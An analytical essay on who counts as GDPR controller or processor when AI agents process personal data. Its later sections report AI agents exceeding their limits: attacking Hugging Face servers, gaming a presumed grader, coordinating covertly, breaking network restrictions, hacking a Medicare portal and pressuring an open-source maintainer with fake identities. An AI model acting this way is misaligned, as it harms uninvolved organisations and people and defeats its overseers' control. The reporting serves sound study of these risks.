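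**A general disposition is not a purpose for particular data.** A trained its model to be thorough, but did not thereby decide why anyone should examine a particular policyholder's marriage. This reply is right about A, but its reason is wrong, because Google's decisions about its search engine were general too. A differs from Google because Google was offering its own search service, whereas A's model was working on C's business. If the processing itself must serve A's purposes, the fourth premise fails. The CJEU has not settled whether it must, so the providers cannot treat the point as closed.

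**Providers often have no influence over a given deployment.** This argument is strongest when C downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. A then processes none of C's data and may not know that C exists. The ICO accepts that a developer may play no role in a customer's processing because it merely produced something the customer decided to use. The ICO also expects companies that modify openly available models on their own hardware to be separate controllers.

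But training alone can hardly make A a joint controller. It influences a downloaded model just as much as one that A hosts, so if it were enough, a company that published a model for free would be a joint controller with everyone who used it. A claimant therefore needs some further link between A and the particular processing. A fixed retention period that served A's research might be such a link, but hosting the model is not, because a processor can host a model too.

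**Contracts name the provider as processor.** Both the ICO and the EDPB hold that the facts prevail over the contract. The contract helps A most when it records a real restriction that A keeps to, such as a promise to use C's data only for C's service.

Respondents also doubted that joint control would help anyone. One trade body warned that the stronger party might push its duties onto the weaker one, and that requests for access to personal data might take longer. A technology company preferred clear contracts that set out roles and liabilities. The ICO answered that joint controllers do not have equal responsibility for everything and can agree on who does what. That would ease the burden on A, but it does not affect whether A meets the definition.

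In December 2024 the ICO kept its position but shifted the emphasis slightly. It called joint control more likely where both parties retain "shared objectives or influence" during deployment. If the "or" means that influence without a shared objective is enough, the ICO's test would be looser than the GDPR, which requires joint controllers to determine purposes and means together.

The ICO does not appear to have revised this analysis since. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*). The same day, it published expectations for developers on five topics, which do not include the allocation of roles: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, personal data in models, and specially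 protected data (Jameson, *Mind the gap*).

The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, added that organisations need evidence of their suppliers' purposes, responsibilities and controls, not just labels or contractual assurances. A code of practice on AI and automated decisions is still to come.

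For now, the better view is that A is C's processor when it hosts the model and uses C's data only to answer C's requests. A becomes a joint controller of particular operations if it decides something essential about them for its own purposes. This view treats A as a controller in fewer cases than the ICO suggests, but it fits the CJEU's judgments more closely.

### SCHUFA as a test

A claimant against A can rely on one more judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

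According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the decisions. A could similarly say that it only provides its model and that C makes the decisions.

The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in protection if only the lender took a "decision". SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it did not know it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision.

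The CJEU held that generating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to contract with someone. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate a score.

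C's agent creates a similar gap. If a customer asks why the insurer thought she was divorcing, C may be unable to explain how the model reached that conclusion. A and B know more about the training but would have no duty to explain anything to her unless they were controllers. C also drew on the model at least as heavily as the lender drew on the score, because C left the entire search to the agent.

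The judgment helps the claimant less on who sets purposes. GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules* reproduces the question that the Wiesbaden court referred, which already described a score passing from "the controller" to a "third-party controller". SCHUFA held consumer data and sold scores based on that data, so its status as a controller was not at issue. The Court decided which controller took the decision, whereas A disputes that it is a controller at all.

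A's role also differed from SCHUFA's. SCHUFA produced a score about OQ herself and sent it out, whereas A supplied software that was later used to draw conclusions about C's customers from C's records. The parallel would be closer if SCHUFA had licensed its formula to a bank, which then applied it to its own customers, but the CJEU did not consider such a case. If A or B instead kept its own database of consumers and sold insurers a "likely to leave" score for each of them, its position would be much like SCHUFA's.

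Article 22 also requires a significant effect. A phone call offering a discount would probably not qualify, but a refusal to renew a policy might. If C's later runs refused renewals largely because of the score stored in step 4, *SCHUFA* would suggest that the decision was made when the agent produced the score. C would then be the obvious party to hold responsible for it, whether or not A was a controller.

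### Company B and a model trained for retention

B's position differs from A's because B trained the model to find out which customers will leave and why, a business aim close to the goal C later typed.

If B fine-tuned the model on records from earlier insurance clients to create a product it could sell, B was the controller for that use of the records. If C sent B its customers' data and asked for a version for C's use alone, the ICO would treat C as a controller and B as either a processor or a joint controller. B's role would depend on whether C had meaningful influence over the main decisions in the fine-tuning. A client that hands over its data and asks for "something that reduces cancellations" may not have much influence over them.

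An ICO example about judgment also fits B. A consultancy analyses the sentiment of queries that people type into a client's application. The consultancy is a processor if it follows the client's instructions, but it could be a joint controller if those instructions are high-level and it uses a lot of its own judgment. B similarly used its own judgment on C's behalf about what predicts a cancellation, but it did so in advance and for insurers in general.

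The argument from influence is therefore stronger against B than against A. B and C also made decisions that complemented each other, since B trained a model to find the reasons customers leave and C used it on its own customers. The case against B is again weakest on whether B had a purpose of its own.

A specialised aim does not prove that B set the purpose. The maker of payroll software does not become a joint controller of every payroll, because designing a product for a purpose is different from pursuing that purpose with somebody's data. B's interest in the results therefore matters a great deal, and that interest depends on the business arrangement.

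| Arrangement | What B gains from the agent's runs | B's likely role in them |
|---|---|---|
| B sells C a copy for a fixed fee, and C runs it | Nothing beyond the fee | Probably none |
| B hosts the model for a fixed fee and does nothing else with the data | Nothing beyond the fee | Processor |
| B hosts the model and takes a share of the premiums it saves | More money when the predictions are accurate | Unsettled |
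| B collects the reasons for leaving to train its next version | Data for its own product | Controller of the collection and training; arguably joint controller of the inferences |

The revenue share is the hardest of these to classify. A share of the savings is still payment, and payment alone does not count as a purpose. But B would earn more from each correct guess about a customer, so it would have a direct interest in the agent learning as much as possible. If B also adjusted its training to raise that income, a court could reasonably find that the inferences served B's purposes as well as C's.

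If B collects the reasons for leaving, it wants the information itself, as the education company wanted Facebook's audience statistics. B is certainly a controller when it trains on those reasons. It could also be a joint controller of step 2, because each divorce the agent infers gives B another training example. The argument would be stronger if B had designed the agent to produce such examples, and weaker if B kept data that C's work would have generated anyway.

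What B tells C also matters, because C has to approve how a ready-made service works. The ICO thinks a developer may be a processor where it gives the customer enough information to verify that the processing is lawful. If B explained that its model uses signs of separation in contact histories, and C accepted this, C adopted that choice. If B knew its model did this but described the product only as a "retention assistant", B chose the data and C had no chance to approve or refuse that choice. B would still need its own purpose to be a joint controller, but it could not easily claim to have followed C's instructions.

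## Whether deployers and users set purposes

Insurer C looks like the obvious controller. It told the agent to cut cancellations and connected it to the customer records, so C decided why the agent would use customers' data. By choosing to use an agent, C arguably chose the means too. Most published opinion supports this answer. Ana Beduschi, a law professor quoted in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, argues that agents should not count as controllers because they "remain tools, albeit sophisticated ones". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the GDPR and India's data protection act take the same approach, treating the agent as the controller's instrument. But it calls this analysis the simplest and the least adequate, because it settles who is liable without establishing whether anyone authorised the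 action.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *goal autonomy*, which only the human user has, from *solution autonomy*, which the agent receives. On that description, C sets the purpose and the agent works out the means. But many of those means are essential, and only a controller may decide essential means. We can treat C as the controller of the whole run only if we accept that, by choosing an agent, C decided to let software make those choices on C's behalf.

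### The Spanish guidance

The most detailed official account is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page document by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It is for organisations that use agents to process personal data, and does not cover domestic use or the development of language models.

The AEPD treats agents as means and says that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself". The controller decides how much the agent may do alone, from only proposing actions that a person carries out to acting while a person watches. On this view, C made a decision about means when it let its agent run without approval, even though the agent then made the detailed choices.

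The AEPD works out the roles of other organisations by first asking what relationship the controller would have with them if the controller did the same work without an agent. It then considers any extra processing that the agent's components cause. If the agent runs entirely on the controller's own machines, no further roles need to be allocated. Otherwise, the roles depend on what passes between the agent and each outside service.

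| Contact with the outside service | Role of the service | AEPD's example | In the insurer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches non-personal information, and the service can't link the request to a user | None | Opening hours, asset prices | Checking a rival's published prices |
| The agent sends non-personal information, but the service links it to a user in order to do its work | Processor | Saving the context of a user's interactions | Drafting a standard letter under an employee's account |
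| The agent sends personal data so that the service can do part of the work | Processor | Storage, translation, reasoning about a task | A's hosted model reads a contact history |
| The agent fetches personal data that another body holds | Separate controller | Public records | Step 3: social media pages |
| The agent passes personal data to another organisation | Depends on the relationship; separate controller in the example | A health facility sends treatment costs to an insurer | Step 5: names go to the broker |
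| Another company supplies the whole agent | Processor | A travel agency | B, if it hosts the agent |

The English version contrasts public records with a car rental agency that the controller has hired, but labels both "controller to controller". A later line seems to treat the agency as a processor, so the agency's label is probably a mistake.

None of the six situations the AEPD lists produces joint controllers, but the ICO considers joint control more likely than a controller-processor arrangement between developers of generative AI and their customers. The two regulators considered different cases, since the Spanish guidance excludes model development and lists services that work for the controller. The AEPD also warns that a supplier may reuse the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model. Nannini and colleagues are more open to joint control. They conclude from the guidance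 that a provider running an agent for a client must document whether it is a controller, processor or joint controller, and that determining this requires legal rather than technical analysis.

The AEPD recognises that agents can go further than their controllers planned, by processing data for new purposes, additional types of data, or data about people whom the processing was never meant to cover. It responds by placing further duties on the controller, who must map the data flows, identify each third party's role, check the terms of service and consider whether an alternative would be better.

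According to the guidance, an agent's access to personal data may come from a user's prompt or from the system's configuration or design, and the controller has had a part in the design "at least by the fact of choosing an agentic AI system". Almost any organisation that installs an agent would meet that standard.

### The UK regulator's position

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO rejects the idea that an agent is a legal entity, though some companies may try to blame their software for mistakes. Many current agents let the deployer set limits, such as a maximum price for purchases or a rule that the agent must ask before opening certain records. The ICO accepts that neither developers nor deployers fully control what an agent does, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

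That report carries little legal weight. The ICO's *Next steps* describes it as early-stage thinking and tells readers not to treat it as guidance.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November, gives a better idea of where its guidance may go. The 37-page document sets out the regulator's current reading of the law under six themes (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document isn't binding, but responses to it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

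*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO is asking for evidence on 30 points, five of them about accountability. One of the five is what developers should tell deployers so that the parties can set out controller and processor roles. This implies that a deployer may need its supplier's help to work out its legal position. Only three points concern fairness and purpose limitation, the fewest for any theme. In one of them, the ICO asks for real examples of how organisations assessed whether a new purpose was compatible with the old one.

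In *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO applied the same approach to companies that use agents to set campaign goals and choose audiences. Its main finding was that agents don't create new data protection requirements for advertisers. An organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run the campaign, and it must understand and oversee the systems it builds, buys or uses. The ICO also warned that these systems may infer things that people never disclosed and wouldn't expect anyone to infer, as C's agent did with the divorces.

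The ICO found that organisations have become more dependent on suppliers for information about how the processing works. A company can therefore have a duty to understand its agent even though a supplier holds most of the information needed to do so.

### Accepting a supplier's fixed terms

Suppose an insurance agency with four staff rents B's agent online and accepts B's terms by ticking a box. The agency can't read B's standing instructions, change how long the agent keeps its notes, or test what the agent does with a customer file.

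The agency is still a controller, because it chose to use the service on its own customers' data for its own purposes. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines add that a small controller's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting terms that break data protection law. In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB said controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. If B refuses to supply this information, the agency's lawful option is not to use the agent.

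Authorities have enforced this against customers. In January 2024 the Danish data protection authority ordered 53 municipalities to change how their schools used Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software. The municipalities had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of Google's own purposes, such as developing its products. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the European Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which data Microsoft would collect and why. The Commission obtained better terms, and in July 2025 the EDPS accepted that it had fixed the problem. An agency with four staff would be unlikely to get Microsoft to negotiate.

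The AEPD suggests gathering evidence beyond the formal paperwork, for instance by running tests or studying incidents that other controllers have reported. The agency deploying the agent may be unable to do much of this. It could more easily give the agent less data, perhaps only names and renewal dates, so that the agent has no contact histories to search for divorces.

The ICO expects suppliers to have good governance in place before a sale and to make sure that a system suits the customer and the task. But failing to do this does not make a supplier a controller.

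So the agency can have duties it can barely perform. It has some protection against punishment, since the CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If B had answered the agency's reasonable questions falsely, the agency might have broken the law without deserving a fine. Its customers could still ask it for their data, and it would have to get the answer from B.

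### An employee's private task

In the Spanish and UK accounts, the organisation that deploys the agent is also the one that wants the result. But an employee may want a result that the organisation doesn't. For example, someone at C might ask the company's agent to find out where a former partner, who is a policyholder, now lives.

The EDPB's guidelines presume that an organisation controls the processing within its activities. But they treat an employee who exceeds their authority and uses data for their own purposes as a controller. In 2019 the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, fined a police officer €1,400 for using official systems to find a slight acquaintance's phone number from a licence plate. The officer had then called the number. The authority did not attribute the breach to the police, because the officer had acted for purely private reasons.

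On that reasoning, C's employee is the controller of the search for the former partner. C deployed the agent and connected the records, but the search did not serve C's purposes. C is still responsible for keeping the records secure, so an authority would ask why the agent ran the search without checking that it was related to work.

The result is different when an employee is doing the company's work but does it badly. In *juris* (2024), a legal publisher sent advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it, and blamed an employee for ignoring instructions. The CJEU held that this excuse was not enough to release the publisher from paying compensation. If C's employee had typed "find out who is divorcing" to meet the quarterly target, C could not disown the request simply because company policy forbade it.

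Agents complicate this because they can mix private and company tasks. If the agent remembers the former partner's new address and uses it next month to decide which customers to call, it is working for C again, and C is the controller of that use. Even when an employee uses the agent for a harmless private task, such as planning a holiday, C may be recording the request in its logs. The AEPD lists the profiling of an agent's own users among the risks that organisations have to manage.

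### A consumer's mailbox

A man connects an agent to his private email account and asks it to sort his messages and draft replies. The account holds fifteen years of correspondence, including a friend's description of her illness, and the friend knows nothing about the agent.

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, describes this as activity with no connection to professional or commercial activity. Examples could include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking. UK law has the same exemption.

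The CJEU interprets the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish parish church had made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The Court held that the exemption did not cover publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read them.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under his roof after attacks on his house. It recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court held in *Ryneš* (2014) that filming even part of a public space was not "purely" personal, because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. But it observed that correspondence and address books remain personal even if they happen to concern other people's private lives.

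The man with the mailbox is therefore probably exempt while the agent sorts messages and drafts replies. He would lose the exemption if he had the agent post his friend's messages on a public website, or to the extent that he used the account for a plumbing business. It is less clear whether he would stay exempt if the agent started searching the web for information about his correspondents. That search extends beyond his private setting, as the camera did, but looking up a friend online is an ordinary part of private life.

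His exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent. Recital 18 states that the GDPR applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for household activities, but it does not specify which of the two a given supplier is. If the supplier is only a processor, it must keep the friend's message secure, but the duties to inform her and answer her requests fall on a controller. The man is the only candidate, and he is exempt, so nobody owes her those duties.

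If the supplier is a controller, she has somebody to ask, and the supplier needs its own legal basis for reading her message. But the supplier has no relationship with her, and it would be intrusive for it to write to everyone who has emailed one of its users. Article 14 waives the duty to inform people when this would take disproportionate effort, so she might learn about the agent only from a public notice.

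Social networks offer a precedent for treating the supplier as a controller. The Article 29 Working Party concluded in 2009 that the networks were controllers even though the household exemption covered most of their users. But the networks also used people's data to sell advertising, whereas an agent that only drafts the man's reply is working for him. It seems best to divide the roles as for company A, so that the supplier is a controller if it keeps messages to improve its product or trains on them (the subject of the Irish regulator's December statement), but looks like a processor when it reads a message just to answer it. In that case the friend has no controller to turn to, and a court that wanted to give her "effective and complete protection" might well stretch the definition of a controller to include the supplier.

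The ICO adds a practical argument for putting more of the responsibility on suppliers. Members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, particularly if its work is too fast or complex for them to follow.

### Two companies' agents exchange data

In step 5, C's agent sent customers' names to a data broker's agent. The AEPD gives a similar example, in which a health facility's agent automatically sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer. The two organisations are separate controllers, as they would be if a clerk had sent the bill.

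If an employee of C, rather than its agent, phoned the broker and read out names, C would be the controller of the disclosure and the broker would be the controller of what it did with the names afterwards. The comparison is less helpful for understanding the relationship between the companies, because the health facility and the insurer had an insurance contract that explained why one would send data to the other. C and the broker may have had no dealings until their agents began to communicate.

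The agents may also agree terms that decide whether the broker is C's processor or a controller. Suppose the broker's agent asks for the names of 500 of C's customers and offers details of their recent house moves in return. If the broker matches the names on C's instructions and then deletes them, it is C's processor for the matching, although it remains the controller of its own database. If the agents agree that the broker may keep the names, it is a controller for that use and, under *Fashion ID*, probably a joint controller with C for the transfer.

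Reed and colleagues cite one way contract law can deal with a bargain like this. Under a United Nations model law, a company is responsible for deals made by its automated contracting system unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. The GDPR has no equivalent rule, and one would do little for C's customers, who took no part in the bargain. Whatever the companies owe each other, C still needs a legal basis for disclosing the names, and the broker needs one for keeping them.

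Errors can spread in the same way. The ICO warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent produces a plausible falsehood and passes it on to other agents. If C's agent wrongly concludes that a customer is divorcing and tells the broker's agent, both companies then hold the falsehood. When the customer gets C to correct it, Article 19 of the GDPR requires C to tell each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. C can tell the broker only if it knows that the broker received the data. The ICO expects this to become harder to know as more communication between agents takes place out of human sight.

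### Whether naming the deployer assumes the answer

Critics can object that the case against the deployer is circular. Under Article 4(7), the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means. The AEPD starts with a controller that has chosen an agent and works out everyone else's role from there. Nannini and colleagues summarise its position as placing responsibility on the controller that "deploys the system and determines its purposes and essential means". That covers a deployer who did determine them, but it doesn't prove that deploying an agent amounts to determining either. C's agent chose which data to use, whom the data would be about, and who would receive them.

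Reed and colleagues explain that regulation normally holds people responsible for what they control, and that an autonomous system can break that connection. The relevant knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the customer, who knows how it will be used. Some risks appear only when several companies' components interact. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that a joint forum of UK regulators, which includes the ICO, calls this the "many hands problem".

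Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the agent mainly responsible, but they also want regulation to cover its suppliers, with duties based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, although such regulation would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

Regulators reply that the deployer had already decided to use the agent and accept the risk. Richard Nevinson's remark in October, that autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance, rests on the same idea. The reply has support in the case law, since Russmedia's general decisions about how its marketplace worked made it a controller for an advertisement it had never seen.

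But the reply holds only if a deployer can tell roughly what risk it is accepting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or for what purposes. Reed and colleagues add that people are not absolutely responsible for their human agents or machines either, because their liability depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took. Both points bear more on whether C was at fault than on whether it was a controller. Google did not foresee that its search engine would return pages about Mario Costeja González's old debts, but the CJEU still treated it as the controller of the search.

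The regulators' reply has another weakness. The ICO says that both developers and deployers control the decision to deploy and how much risk to tolerate. A also decided to release its model and accepted that customers might misuse it. If accepting a risk were enough to set a purpose, A would be a controller every time anyone used the model. The ICO avoids this result in its own supply-chain analysis, where it allows that a developer may play no role in a customer's processing.

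C is different because the agent was working on C's customers' data towards a goal that C had set for its own benefit. The employee's private search supports this, because C deployed the same agent there but was not the controller of the search. *Rise of the Helpful Machines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, calls the allocation of roles for an agent's decisions a novel question and advises organisations that develop and deploy agents to consider how to maintain their influence. The advice is sensible, but C's status can't depend on whether C follows it.

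## Subgoals nobody specified: what they are and what agents have done

A deployer can knowingly accept the risk of using an agent only if it has some idea of what the agent might do unasked. Events in 2026 provided much evidence about this, including cases where agents attacked the computer systems of organisations uninvolved in their task.

A *subgoal* is an intermediate aim that an agent adopts to reach the goal someone gave it. It is *unspecified* if no person wrote it down, asked for it or approved it. Many unspecified subgoals are harmless. Insurer C, for example, never told its agent to open the customer database but would have expected it to. The table separates that case from four other ways an agent can come to pursue something nobody specified.

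| Type | In the insurer example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied step | The agent opens the contact histories that C connected | Anyone at C would have approved it beforehand |
| Unexpected route | The agent infers divorces, because divorcing couples may drop joint policies | It helps with C's goal, but C had not thought of it |
| Misread instruction | The employee types "motor policies only" to limit whose records the agent reads; the agent applies the limit only to the offers it drafts | It stops when the employee rewords the request |
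| Trained aim | The agent relabels cancellations as "transfers", so that the quarterly figure falls | It continues where it does not help with the goal, and appears in unrelated tasks |
| Planted aim | A social media page contains a line telling AI agents to send it the contact histories | It disappears when C removes the text and repeats the run |

A trained or planted aim fits the definition of a subgoal only loosely, because it doesn't have to serve C's goal. But C still faces much the same problem, since its agent is doing something nobody at C wanted.

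The types can also overlap. Company B's fine-tuning may have rewarded the model for finding out why customers leave. Inferring divorces could then be a method that any capable model would have found, or a behavior that B trained. C could not tell which from the log of a single run, and would learn more by giving the same task to A's original model and checking whether it also looked for divorces. The answer would affect whom C's customers might hold responsible.

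### An old prediction about resources and access

Researchers expected some unspecified subgoals long before anyone could observe them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. In Omohundro's example, a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess might break into other machines to get more computing power, which would help it play better.

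Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so we should expect agents with very different goals to adopt them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his list of such aims includes self-preservation, better reasoning and more resources.

More money, information or access gives an agent more plans to choose from, and extra options rarely make the best available plan worse. An agent that is good at choosing plans will therefore tend to collect these resources when they are easy to get, even if it does not value them for their own sake. The argument shows only that the resources would be useful, and whether a particular model pursues them also depends on what its training taught it to do and to avoid.

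When a goal concerns people, personal data are one of these resources. C might want to sell more policies, detect fraud or collect late payments, and its agent could do any of these better with more information about the customers. An agent can therefore have a reason to gather personal data even when its goal doesn't refer to any.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent received software with a known flaw and instructions to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves an attack worked. Under those instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

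Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

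Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce correct answers without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their logs for the intended method. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat one, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the grading worked.

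According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used Hugging Face users' login credentials, which they had found exposed online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to Elastic, a security software vendor, Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents had reached was solutions to hacking challenges in five datasets.

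The agents therefore seem to have taken little personal data, though they came close to taking more. A login credential tied to an individual user is probably itself personal data. OpenAI also lists Hugging Face's internal messaging platform among the services its research model accessed, and staff messages usually contain information about people.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues could study motives because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' "chains of thought", the text a model writes while working out what to do. They had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

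- 97 wanted information about the grading program or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other agents' attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally;
- 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers may not be accurate. The 66 agents fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction well because they sought access for whatever it might later make possible, often without a clear idea of how the attack would help with their own task.

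In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described in August, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, so a misread instruction does not explain the attack. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. The transcripts undercut part of the account in Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the models had not been explicitly hacking and might not even have regarded their work as cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

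The attack fits a trained aim better. Information from Hugging Face might help an agent look as if it had succeeded, but it can't make an unexploitable flaw exploitable. OpenAI's account of the training supports this reading. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for submitting the copy. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model.

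However, the instructions stated what would make an agent fail, so some of the agents' attention to the grading may have come from the prompt. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source on that point.

The help that agents gave one another is stronger evidence of a trained aim. Some risked or abandoned their own tasks to collect information for the rest. An agent that gives up its chance of completing a task is not pursuing that task, though several of these agents reasoned that they had already lost their chance. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which models learned to collaborate through an official tool. In a separate episode reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. When its moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the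 others to find.

The 25 agents with assignments were partly pursuing planted aims. The text that planted them came from other agents, many running on the same model, not from a hostile stranger. But an agent that accepts tasks from a message board has much the same weakness as one that obeys instructions on a web page.

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its commercial products. It later found in preliminary experiments that its production set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A company like C should therefore expect such behaviour far less often than it occurred in the test.

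### Ordinary tasks with the same result

A hacking test gives agents a reason to think about hacking, but OpenAI's report also describes incidents in training tasks that had nothing to do with security. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, so it tried to break through its network restrictions to reach them. Another needed a file from a protein database and tried to find it on Hugging Face, using a site user's access token that was already exposed online. A third had to publish a post on a test social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

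All three agents interpreted their tasks correctly and took unexpected steps that would have helped to complete them. OpenAI says that in cases such as the social media post, the model received a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. A step that one agent finds by reasoning can therefore become a trained habit in later versions of the model. A deployer may then be unable to tell whether an agent reasoned its way to the step or learned it in training.

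The incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also began with an ordinary request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

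OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

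This incident is the closest to the insurer example, because the person who set the task wanted information and the agent looked for it in places they had not mentioned. Looking up published statistics was an implied step. Breaking into the portal was probably an unexpected route to better data. It could also reflect a trained habit of probing any system that blocks the way, especially as the agent had just tried another closed source. There is much less evidence about why the agent broke in than there is for Hugging Face, and not enough to decide between these explanations.

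OpenAI documented the incident internally by 12 August, almost two months later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the files had contained personal data covered by the GDPR, the one-month limit for telling the people concerned would have passed before the company knew about the incident.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

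In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's account of 122 runs with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

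*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a configuration that was not commercially available.

These counts do not show why the models acted as they did. The models presumably meant the attack to help solve the challenge, which would make the attack an unexpected route to a solution, but a habit from training could also have produced it. The models could also have wrongly believed that the project and its maintainer were part of the exercise.

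A false belief is a more plausible explanation for four earlier incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. All four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If Claude relied on that statement, it read and followed its instructions correctly, but the instructions were wrong. None of the table's five types quite fits this, though "misread instruction" is the closest. A deployer could make the same mistake by telling an agent that a customer database holds only invented test records when it holds real ones.

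### How often agents use personal data they do not need

None of these incidents is known to have exposed large amounts of personal data, and most arose in hacking tests. Researchers have studied how agents handle personal data in office work by building simulated workplaces and counting what the agents use or reveal.

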